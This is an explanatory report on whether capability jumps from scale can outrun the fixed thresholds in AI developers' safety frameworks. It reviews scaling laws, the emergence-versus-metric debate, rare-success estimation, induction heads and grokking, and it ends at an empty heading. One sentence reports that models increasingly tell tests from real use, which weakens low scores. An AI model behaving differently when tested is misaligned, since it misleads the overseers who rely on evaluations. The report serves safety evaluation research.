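# Abrupt capability gains from scale and the fixed capability thresholds in AI developers' safety frameworks

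## What scale, benchmark scores and capability thresholds are

AI developers' safety frameworks are policies for handling severe risks from their own models, such as help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Most rely on capability thresholds, which describe levels of dangerous ability at which the company will put stronger safeguards in place. Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review with contributions from over 100 experts. For such a policy to work, the developer has to detect a dangerous ability before anyone can misuse it. How much warning the developer gets depends partly on whether abilities improve gradually as models grow or jump between two tests.

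### Parameters, tokens and compute

A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text from the tokens before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. Researchers write N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens.

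Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the whole run, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, showed how to estimate it from N and D. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes a second pass, backwards through the network, at about twice the cost: another 4N. That makes 6N operations per token, and over D tokens

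C ≈ 6ND

A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) lists these figures for Meta's Llama 3 70B. The rule leaves out some operations that depend on how much text the model reads at once, but it is good enough for comparing runs that differ by factors of ten.

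### The scaling law for loss

Loss measures a model's average error in predicting the next token. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over all tokens and expressed in nats. Lower is better, and a loss of zero would mean the model was always certain and always right. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 7 means the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

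Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls smoothly as models, datasets and compute grow, along trends that in some cases span more than seven orders of magnitude. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, then trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and it shrinks as the model grows. B/D^b is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text, D. The constants A, B, a and b come from fitting the formula to data and aren't derived from theory.

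They are also easy to get wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and that rounding in the published exponents had biased the formula's predictions. Their own fit gives E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. With these values the 70-billion-parameter, 15-trillion-token model comes out at 1.82 + 0.08 + 0.03 = 1.93 nats, a perplexity of about 6.9. Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their results, has the same number of parameters but only 1.4 trillion training tokens, and comes out at 1.97 nats, or a perplexity of 7.2. So nearly eleven times the compute buys about 0.04 nats. (This is an illustration of the formula rather than a measurement of Llama 3, which used different text and lies far outside the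 range of the fit.)

The formula also helps determine how to divide a fixed amount of compute between parameters and tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. The 15-trillion-token model has more than 200. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers overtrain in this way on purpose, because a small model is cheaper to run once people start using it. Overtraining makes the loss only slightly higher for the same compute. On the constants above, a model with about 230 billion parameters trained on 4.6 trillion tokens would use the same compute and reach a loss of 1.92 nats instead of 1.93, but it would be three times the size.

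Scaling laws are less general than the word "law" suggests. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the relation as a local empirical model whose slope can vary between experimental settings. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Hoffmann formula on training runs larger than those used to fit it, and the formula's predictions got worse as the gap in compute grew. Loss is still the most regular quantity in the field, but that is of limited help to safety policy because nobody defines thresholds for dangerous abilities in terms of loss.

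### Benchmarks, metrics and chance

Researchers measure what a model can do with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a way of checking the answers. A metric is the rule that turns those answers into a score. It may count an answer as right only if every part of it is right (exact match), or it may give partial credit. Chance performance is the score expected from guessing. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects with four options per question, chance is 25%. BLOOM-560M, a small open model, scores 24.2%, so the test detects essentially no knowledge. On HumanEval, which requires the model to write short working programs, guessing would score close to zero, and the same model scores 0.6%.

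A smooth loss curve does not determine the shape of a benchmark curve, because loss is an average over all kinds of text and a benchmark tests only a small part of it. If one token in 10,000 requires a particular skill, and a model's loss on those tokens falls from 3 nats (poor) to zero (perfect), its average loss falls by 0.0003 nats, too little to notice. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that two models can have the same average loss with the errors spread differently over the tokens, and that single tasks may improve, level off or get worse while the average falls.

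The other reason is the scoring. The usual metric for multiple-choice questions counts only which option the model ranks first, so the probability of the right answer can rise for a long time without raising the score, until it exceeds that of the most likely wrong answer. Depending on the task and the metric, the score can stay flat, rise gradually or jump while loss falls steadily.

Scaling up training can raise some benchmark scores much more than others. Llama 3 70B has 70 billion parameters, like its predecessor, Llama 2 70B, but was trained with 7.5 times the compute. The score rose from 29.9% to 52.4% on HumanEval, from 69.8% to 79.2% on MMLU, and from 87.3% to 88.0% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the plausible continuation of a passage. Meta also changed the training data, so compute does not explain all of the gains. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) notes that existing scaling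 laws typically predict only loss, so when Meta's engineers planned their largest model, they had to fit a second curve to predict benchmark accuracy from loss.

### Gains that do not come from pretraining

Pretraining produces a base model, which developers then refine through post-training. This includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Developers can also give the model tools such as a web browser, or let it write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, which uses more compute when the model is run. All of these methods can make the model more capable without changing N, D or the compute spent on pretraining.

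*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) measures such improvements by how much extra training compute would have had the same effect. Most of the techniques it surveyed were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These figures are rough conversions from published results and vary by task. They also predate the reasoning models of the following years, so they are better evidence that the effect is large than of its current size. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that improvements over the previous year had come increasingly from post-training and from compute at the time of use, though larger pretraining runs continued to help.

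Scale is now one of several sources of capability gains. A benchmark score depends not only on the model but also on the harness, which is the software around the model in a test (its tools, memory, prompts and time limits), and on elicitation, which is testers' efforts to bring out the most the model can do. A developer can test a model in March, add better tools in June, and have a more capable system without any more pretraining compute.

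### What "emergent" means

An emergent ability is usually defined as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. The definition comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which collects dozens of reported cases. The paper adds that extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted such an ability. On a graph, the score stays near chance over a long range of scale and then climbs well above it.

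*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) traces the term to George Henry Lewes, who coined it in 1877, and its wide recognition to the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued in 1972 that large systems have properties one cannot work out from the behaviour of a few of their parts. On Anderson's definition, emergence means that the network has reorganised internally, and an abrupt benchmark curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for that. This is a fair objection to how machine-learning researchers use the word. But a developer deciding when to add safeguards mostly needs to know how much warning it will get, and the definition of Wei and colleagues suits that purpose.

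Wei and colleagues make two claims, that the ability appears abruptly and that nobody could have predicted it from smaller models. They join the claims with "thus", but the ability's absence in smaller models doesn't quite imply that it was unpredictable. A forecaster can't extrapolate from a score stuck at chance, but might be able to extrapolate from some other measurement of the same small models.

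Whether a change in test results is abrupt is a separate question from whether it was predictable. Suppose a model passes a 100-part task if it completes at least 80 parts, and four successive models complete 50, 60, 70 and 80. The results change abruptly from three fails to a pass, but anyone tracking the number of completed parts would have expected this. Now suppose six successive models take a test with four options per question. The first three each score 25%, and the next three score 29%, 33% and 37%. The score never rises by more than four points at a time, but a forecaster who extrapolated from the first three models would have expected it to stay at 25%.

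People often use "emergent" for any sudden jump in capability. Bengio and colleagues give the example of adding large numbers, where models improved sharply because users prompted them to work step by step, not because of a change in scale. They also report that researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are.

### Thresholds, triggers and if-then commitments

A capability threshold describes something a model could do in the world, such as giving a novice meaningful help in making and using a biological weapon. Developers cannot observe this directly, so they rely on benchmark scores, trials by experts and reports of misuse. A trigger is the evidence or event that leads a developer to act as if the model had reached the threshold.

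A model may have the dangerous ability a threshold describes without its developer detecting it, perhaps because the test was too easy to fail or the elicitation was too weak. Bengio and colleagues add that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use, which makes low scores harder to trust. A developer may also act before a model reaches the threshold. In 2025, several companies applied stronger safeguards because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed one.

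An if-then commitment ties a capability to the safeguards it would require. For example, if testing finds that a model can meaningfully assist novices with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, then the developer will add tighter security, limits on deployment and real-time monitoring. The appeal is that people who disagree about when such a model will arrive, or whether it ever will, can still agree on what to do if it does. Frameworks differ a good deal in how they word the conditions and the safeguards, but all of them need someone to test models often and early enough for the safeguards to be in place in time.

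Abrupt gains make that harder. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to figures cited by Bengio and colleagues, so a successor released eighteen months later may have about eleven times the compute. That is roughly the step from Chinchilla to Llama 3 70B, a difference of 0.04 nats on the formula above, and no one can tell from that difference whether a particular dangerous ability has moved by two points or by sixty. Suppose a developer judges that a score of 60% on some test corresponds to its threshold. Its current model scores 15%, and the successor scores 80%. Neither score is close to the threshold, and the developer learns that it has crossed it only once the more dangerous model exists. If the developer had predicted the jump, it could have built the safeguards during training, and if the gain had been gradual, an intermediate score would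 have given it some warning even without a prediction.

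## How the choice of metric turns steady improvement into a jump

Wei and colleagues based their claim on published results for several families of language models, a family being a set of models that one developer built in much the same way at different sizes. The main ones were OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. In most of the tests, the prompt showed the model a few solved examples and then a new problem, with no further training. The table lists some of the points at which scores first rose well above chance:

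| Task | Family | Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10²² | 13 billion |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 175 billion |
| MMLU, average over 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 175 billion |
| TruthfulQA (questions chosen to trip up GPT-3) | Gopher | 5.0 × 10²³ | 280 billion |
| Word in Context (does a word mean the same in two sentences?) | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 540 billion |

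A flat curve can be misleading, as results on the Word in Context benchmark show. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. They proposed building a model with a different design. PaLM later beat chance with GPT-3's basic design and about eight times the compute.

Many more cases came from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks from many researchers. Two members of the team sorted 210 of these by hand. They classed 67 as emergent and 58 as rising smoothly, and on another 45 no model beat chance. The remaining 40 fitted none of these groups, often because the results were too noisy or were unrelated to model size. The emergent tasks showed no clear pattern by type, and mathematics had a relatively low share of them.

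The compute at which an ability appears also varies between model families. On the same arithmetic benchmark, LaMDA needed about five times as much compute as GPT-3. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where LaMDA and GPT-3 models did not, even though those models were larger and trained with more compute.

These graphs have few points at the largest scales. The two largest GPT-3 models differ about 14-fold in training compute, the two largest Gopher models 43-fold, and the two largest Chinchilla models 66-fold. If one model scores at chance and the next scores far above it, the graph can't show whether the ability appeared suddenly or improved steadily between them.

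Wei and colleagues also noted that exact match can hide gradual progress on long answers. For six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA's scores jumped, they found that loss on the correct answer fell steadily as the models grew, even among models too small to score above chance. The small models were therefore improving in a way that their scores did not show. But Wei and colleagues could not predict from the loss when the scores would jump, and they considered the metric an incomplete explanation because many of the emergent tasks were simple classification, which does not require long answers.

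### Exact match and long answers

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that a model's error on each token falls smoothly with scale, and that the jump in measured ability comes mainly from a metric that distorts this trend. The paper also attributes part of the jump to small test sets, which miss rare successes, and to testing too few large models.

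The distortion is easiest to see with exact match. Suppose an answer has L tokens, and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that the whole answer is right is p multiplied by itself L times:

exact match = p^L

The expected number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises.

| Chance that each token is right (p) | Wrong tokens expected in 10 | Exact match, L = 5 | Exact match, L = 10 | Exact match, L = 50 |
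|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 3% | 0.1% | about 0 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 33% | 11% | 0.001% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 59% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 77% | 60% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 95% | 90% | 61% |

For a ten-token answer, raising token accuracy p from 0.5 to 0.8 adds 11 points to the exact-match score, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.95, a step half as large, adds 49. The slope of the curve is L × p^(L−1), where L is the number of tokens in the answer, so one more percentage point of token accuracy adds about 0.02 points of exact match at p = 0.5 and about 6 at p = 0.95.

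Scale raises the exact-match score by lowering the loss. A loss of ℓ nats on a token means the model gave it a probability of e^(−ℓ), so the score on an L-token answer is e^(−Lℓ). Halving the loss therefore replaces the score with its square root. Suppose the loss on the answer tokens halves with every tenfold increase in parameters, from 0.8 nats to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. For ten-token answers, the scores would be 0.03%, 2%, 14%, 37% and 61%.

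The scores stay flat for a long stretch and then climb fairly gently. They would jump only if loss fell faster or if there were gaps between the models tested. Someone who tested only the second and fourth models in this series would see scores of 2% and then 37%.

The formula assumes that errors in different tokens are independent and that every token is equally hard. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that neither assumption is true, but find that the approximation reproduces the general shape of the published curves. In addition problems, a model that fails to carry a digit may get several digits wrong together, while one that has learned the procedure tends to get them all right. In the extreme case, p = 0.8 could mean that 80% of answers are perfect and the rest are wrong in every token. Exact match would then be 80% instead of the 11% the formula gives.

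Unequal difficulty has the opposite effect. If a model gets nine tokens right 99% of the time and the tenth only 10% of the time, its average token accuracy is 90%, but it gets the whole answer right only 9% of the time, not the 35% expected if every token were right 90% of the time. For a single question with a single correct string, multiplying the token probabilities is exact as long as each is the chance of getting that token right given that all the earlier ones were right. The error comes from replacing them with one average.

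A discontinuous metric can turn steady improvement into a jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives a simple example, in which a hidden score z rises with the logarithm of scale and the benchmark records 1 if z is above a cut-off and 0 otherwise. The recorded result jumps from 0 to 1 even though z rises smoothly. A benchmark averages over many questions, so its overall score still climbs gradually if their cut-offs are spread out, and jumps only if many questions pass their cut-offs at about the same scale.

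### Retesting GPT-3 and recounting BIG-Bench

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation on the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI then offered to outside users, which ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. Under exact match, scores jumped as model size increased when the answer had four or five digits.

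The researchers then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. They report that performance by this measure improved smoothly with model size. When they went back to exact match and generated many more test problems, every model scored above zero, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as p^L predicts.

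Berti and colleagues doubt that edit distance measures arithmetic at all. If the correct sum is 9724 and the model answers 2724, the edit distance is a single token but the answer is off by 7,000. They also find the edit-distance curves less regular than claimed. The exact-match results from the larger test set look smooth only on a logarithmic axis, which compresses the rise from under 10% to nearly 100%.

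They are right about the size of that rise. But the larger test set matters more for whether the rise was predictable, because it replaces a row of zeros with scores of 0.01%, 0.1% and 2%, which show a forecaster the trend.

Schaeffer and colleagues reanalyzed BIG-Bench results to test whether emergence goes with particular tasks or with particular metrics. They gave each combination of task, metric and model family an "emergence score", which divides the range of the results by the typical change from one model size to the next. At most five of the 39 metrics showed possible emergence. They also found that, in a list of emergent abilities Wei had compiled by hand, over 92% of the BIG-Bench cases used either exact string match or multiple-choice grade, which marks the model's top option right or wrong.

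That is suggestive, but the 92% is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics. If most do, most emergent cases would fall under them whatever the cause. Berti and colleagues also report that the cut-off for the emergence score was 100, which they consider too strict. In their example, four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The range is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the emergence score is 8.5, below even the cut-off of 20 that they suggest instead. The measure therefore seems poorly suited to model families with only a few sizes.

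Schaeffer and colleagues then took tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice grade jumped and rescored them with the Brier score. This metric adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives to the options and the correct values (1 for the right option, 0 for the others), so it changes when the probabilities shift slightly, even if the model's top choice stays the same. The jumps disappeared under the Brier score, but there were only three such tasks, and Berti and colleagues note that one of them, on Swahili proverbs, had not been emergent under the multiple-choice grade either.

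The last experiment deliberately produced jumps in image models, where the researchers knew of no reports of abrupt gains. They trained small networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead measured the share of images with an error below a fixed cut-off, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly for some cut-offs. They got the same effect with models that classified handwritten characters by giving credit only when a model classified every image in a sequence correctly. These results show that a metric can make smooth progress look like a jump, but not that metrics caused the jumps in language models.

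Schaeffer put the conclusion more strongly to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI, than the paper does: "The mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric." The paper explicitly does not rule out emergent abilities in language models, and claims only that some of the reported cases appear to come from how researchers analyzed the results.

### Why multiple-choice scores are harder to extrapolate

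A forecaster who knows how the probabilities of the correct tokens are changing can estimate an exact-match score, but not a multiple-choice score, which also depends on the probabilities the model assigns to the wrong options. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced this problem through each step of the scoring, using five model families and twelve benchmarks, in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*

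The scoring starts with the log probability that the model assigns to the correct option, out of everything it could have written. The software converts this to an ordinary probability, then discards everything except the available options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. It marks the question right if the correct option has the highest probability.

At each step, the researchers measured how closely the result for each question tracked training compute across the models in a family. On ARC Challenge, a science benchmark, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the first step. That share fell to 40% once the calculation included the wrong options, and it fell further when answers were finally marked right or wrong.

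Suppose a model answers a four-option question with the option it gives the highest probability, and it gives the correct option 0.4. It answers correctly if the remaining 0.6 is split evenly among the three wrong options, but incorrectly if one wrong option gets all of it. The trend in the correct option's probability is therefore not enough to predict when the model will answer correctly. For example, if that probability rises from 0.02 to 0.06 to 0.18 over three model sizes while the strongest wrong option's rises from 0.05 to 0.10 to 0.12, the answers are wrong, wrong and then right. If the wrong option starts at 0.01 instead, they are right, wrong and then right again.

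Wrong options tend to gain probability as models grow, because larger models put more weight on any plausible continuation. Wei and colleagues had found a related pattern on three emergent classification tasks. The average log probabilities of the right and wrong answers moved together until, at a certain scale, they separated and accuracy rose.

Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the problem either. When probability moves from one wrong option to another, the effect on the score depends on whether either was close to overtaking the right one, so the shifts don't cancel out. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend to each wrong option on each question, but for any given probability of the right answer, the probability of a wrong one could vary by several orders of magnitude. They leave open whether these trends can be extrapolated.

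This finding also limits the 2023 paper's advice that continuous metrics are probably better for forecasting. The Brier score is continuous, but it is calculated from the rescaled probabilities, so it includes the fluctuations in the wrong options. Switching to it recovered little of the lost correlation. A continuous metric can therefore remove a jump from a graph without making the next model's score much easier to predict.

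### Successes too rare to see

A model can also score zero because the test has too few questions. At p = 0.5 and L = 10, a model gets about one answer in a thousand exactly right. It would have a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions and a 37% chance on a test of 1,000. A tester would need about 3,000 questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one correct answer.

Writing thousands of new questions is expensive, so Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, had the model attempt the same questions many times. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers until one or two pass, then divides the number of passes by the number of attempts to estimate the success rate. If the first pass comes on attempt 20,000, the estimate is 0.005%. They stopped at around 100,000 attempts per question, which let them detect success rates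 of around one in 100,000 that a conventional test would have recorded as zero.

With these measurements they could fit a curve. If the loss on each token of the answer falls as a power of model size N, and all tokens improve at the same rate, the success rate should follow

success rate = exp(−c / N^a)

where c and a are constants for the task. This is the p^L formula with the scaling law for loss put into it. Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, fitted the curve to all but the largest, and used it to predict the largest. On HumanEval, the programming benchmark, they predicted 5.987% for one series and measured 5.990%.

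That was the best of their four predictions. In relative terms, the second HumanEval prediction was about 3% too high and the one for a date-reasoning task was 2% too high. On Emoji Movie, where the model has to name a film from a string of emojis, they predicted 0.311% and measured 0.261%, so the prediction was 19% too high. Wei and colleagues had listed Emoji Movie among the tasks on which no model before PaLM beat chance, so even this forecast is much better than extrapolating from zero.

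The same curve can be applied to three-digit addition, a standard example of emergence. Berti and colleagues cite an earlier result in which a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Fitted to the first two scores, the curve predicts about 72% for the third. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone choosing the curve now already knows the third score, and because small changes in the first score shift the prediction. If the first score were really 0.5%, the prediction would be 81%, and if it were 1.5%, the prediction would be 63%. But a jump from 8% to 80% between two models so far apart in size is clearly compatible with a smooth trend.

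PassUntil has limits that matter for safety testing. It doesn't work where guessing can succeed, which rules out ordinary multiple-choice tests. It also needs a fast and reliable way to check each answer. Hu and colleagues had not tried it on models with 10 billion parameters or more.

Some tasks did not follow the curve even at this resolution. Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks that require the model to pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples. On five of them, the success rate grew faster and faster relative to the curve, which they call accelerated emergence. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded, so there were too few points to judge. They also proved that if every step of a multi-step task follows the curve, success on the whole task will follow it or fall behind it, so the need to get many steps right can't explain the acceleration. They suspect that a second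 internal mechanism takes over in larger models, though they call their own check of this idea superficial. Wei and colleagues had classified this group of tasks as improving smoothly, so performance that looks unremarkable on the usual graph may still be hard to forecast.

### When whole-task success is what matters

Exact match is the right metric for some dangerous uses, even if it distorts a smoother underlying trend. Suppose an AI agent has to complete ten steps in a row to break into a network, with no one to correct it, and the attack fails if any step fails. If the steps are independent, raising its reliability per step from 80% to 95% raises its chance of completing the attack from 11% to 60%. Gradual improvement in each step therefore produces a jump in both the score and the actual danger.

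Hu and colleagues similarly object that showing some other metric is smooth does not explain the sudden rise in the metric that people care about. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the dispute is partly about how a metric relates to mastery of the task, not just its mathematical form. Schaeffer and colleagues largely concede this. They write that the best metric may depend on human preferences, and that they know of no research on whether people judge model outputs in an all-or-nothing way.

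Some threats don't require a model to get every step right. A person who uses a model for advice can retry a failed step, look it up elsewhere or ask an expert, so a model that gets eight steps out of ten right may already help a lot. For that kind of misuse, partial credit reflects the risk better than exact match, which would make the model look harmless for too long. Which metric is misleading therefore depends on who or what fills in the missing steps.

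Another objection is that researchers often find the smooth metric only after the jump. Schaeffer and colleagues started from tasks already known to show jumps and looked for a metric that removed them. A developer has to choose its metric before training the next model, and also has to know how that metric translates into success on the whole task.

This problem is more serious for some tasks than for others. When each question has one correct answer, the loss on that answer can always be measured, and p^L or a similar formula roughly converts it to accuracy. A program or an attack plan can be right in many ways, so no single reference answer can supply a loss to use as the smooth metric. The most worrying capabilities mostly involve tasks of this kind. PassUntil avoids the problem by measuring success directly, but it works only once the success rate is high enough to detect.

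### Jumps on continuous metrics

If the choice of metric fully explained the jumps, they should all disappear on a continuous metric. Wei and colleagues tested this on three tasks where the model writes out its answer, using every applicable metric in BIG-Bench, including several that give partial credit. The jumps remained on every metric. Berti and colleagues cite these results, along with a jump in French-to-English translation, as evidence that some abilities are emergent regardless of the metric.

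The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a metric that gives partial credit isn't necessarily smooth. The translation result used BLEU, which counts how many short sequences of words the model's text shares with a reference text. Schaeffer and colleagues show in an appendix that BLEU can give a score of zero to an error-free answer shorter than four words, because it multiplies together the results for sequences of one, two, three and four words. In their simulations, both BLEU and ROUGE, another common text metric, fell sharply when the error rate per token rose only slightly. They did not examine BLEURT, which Wei and colleagues also used.

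Better evidence comes from experiments that used continuous metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that performance on some benchmarks began to improve only once pretraining loss fell below a certain level, even when measured by the Brier score and the probability of the correct answer. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at the same time.

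*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. Their results on tasks such as addition fell into separate clusters of success and failure. To check whether exact-match scoring caused the clusters, the researchers replaced it with the highest loss on any single token of the answer, which changes continuously if the loss on each token does. The clusters remained, so a cut-off in the scoring can't be their only cause.

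Berti and colleagues describe an analysis by Sun and Wang (2025) of 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones, all from a public leaderboard. None of the twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition with size. This counts against the idea that all models suddenly gain an ability at the same size. It is weaker evidence about any one developer's models, because the analysis pools models with different data and designs. If each model family jumped at a different size, the combined curve would still look gradual.

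The choice of metric and the small test sets account for a good part of the original evidence, particularly the arithmetic results, where the prediction of small but nonzero scores held up when Schaeffer and colleagues tested it. But the experiments with continuous metrics show that some of the abruptness comes from training itself.

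## How abrupt changes arise in training itself

An ability can appear suddenly during a single training run, as one model trains on more text, or between models of different sizes, the case Wei and colleagues plotted. It can also appear in one run and not in another of the same size on the same data. People call all three emergence, but they matter differently for safety testing. A developer that tests the finished model will catch a jump that happened halfway through its training, while a jump from one model to its larger successor can cross a capability threshold without warning.

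The best evidence that some jumps are real comes from single training runs, because researchers can save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training and look at what changed inside it.

### Induction heads

Language models process text in a series of layers, which contain attention heads. An attention head gives each earlier token a weight and carries information from the heavily weighted tokens to the current position. An induction head is an attention head that completes repeated patterns. If "Mrs Dursley" has appeared in a text and the model reaches "Mrs" again, the head finds the earlier "Mrs" and raises the probability of whatever came after it. To do this, it normally relies on another head in an earlier layer that labels each token with the one before it.

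Olsson, Elhage and colleagues followed 34 models through training in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). To measure in-context learning, or how much earlier text helps a model predict later text, they took the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than one layer, the difference was below 0.15 nats at first, rose to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window. Loss is continuous, so a scoring cut-off can't explain this jump.

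The change was big enough to leave a visible bump in the overall training loss, whereas an ability like arithmetic affects too few tokens to do so. The change also made some predictions worse. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the models got better at completing later appearances of "Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because every earlier "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley".

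Two experiments suggest that induction heads cause the improvement. One-layer models normally can't form these heads and barely improve. When the researchers changed the design so that one layer was enough, one-layer models improved too, and deeper models improved earlier. Removing the heads from small trained models also removed much of their in-context learning, and nearly all of it in attention-only models. For large models, Olsson and colleagues could only show that the two changes coincided, which is weaker evidence, particularly with about 15 checkpoints per model.

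The internal scores tracked in the earlier work rose together with the behaviour, so they gave no warning. Later work on small models looked for what happens before the jump. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) identified three smaller circuits that have to interact before induction heads form. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) found that, in a simplified model, the time until they form grows with the square of the length of the text. This makes it possible to forecast when a jump will come, but only for one mechanism on a minimal task.

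This jump has little to do with model size. It came after about the same number of tokens in small and large models, and their scores just after it were about the same. For the large models, this was only 1–2% of the way through training. Nearly every finished language model has been through the jump, so a graph comparing finished models would not show it.

### Grokking: memorising first and generalising later

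Grokking is a long delay between memorising a set of examples and learning the rule behind them. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a network with about 400,000 parameters on division modulo 97. Modular arithmetic works like a clock, on which 9 + 5 = 2, but here with 97 hours instead of 12. They trained the network on half of all possible equations and tested it on the rest. It got nearly all the training equations right within 1,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the parameters). It showed very little sign of learning on the test equations until 100,000 steps, and it needed almost a million to get nearly all of them right.

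Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens during the delay. They trained a one-layer network to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The finished network turns the numbers into angles on a circle and adds the angles. It then scores each possible answer c with a sum of waves of the form

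cos(w(a + b − c))

where w is a frequency. Each wave peaks when c is the correct answer. The network uses five main frequencies, and the waves all reinforce each other only at that answer.

The researchers knew the five frequencies, so they could measure how much the network relied on them at any point in training. They removed everything else from its output and measured the loss, then removed only those frequencies and measured it again. In the first 1,400 epochs (passes through the training examples), the network memorised the examples. From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, its loss on new pairs stayed high, but the loss using only the five frequencies began to fall, and the loss without them rose. The network was gradually replacing memorised answers with the general method. Loss on new pairs dropped suddenly only after epoch 9,400, when weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, removed what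 was left of the memorised answers.

About 8,000 epochs of gradual progress came before the visible jump. This is the best case for thinking that abrupt changes have hidden precursors, but its use for forecasting is limited because the researchers got the frequencies from the finished network, and a developer would need them beforehand. Nanda and colleagues also write that they had no general way to predict when the jump would come, even with these measures.

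Grokking depends heavily on the training conditions. Nanda's networks did not grok without weight decay or similar regularization, and with enough data the delay before generalization disappeared. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. Grokking usually occurs when a network trains on a small set of examples thousands of times, whereas language models see most of their training text once.

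*Convergent Evolution* (2026) tested the comparison. During ordinary language pretraining, the internal patterns that models use to represent numbers developed smoothly from the start. Models trained only on nine-digit addition also learned smoothly. On three-digit addition, one run improved abruptly after 1.5 to 2 billion tokens, while another never generalised, even though the two differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. Grokking is therefore probably a poor model of how frontier systems acquire most of their abilities, although it does show that a network can change internally long before its test score does.

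### Grammar in BERT

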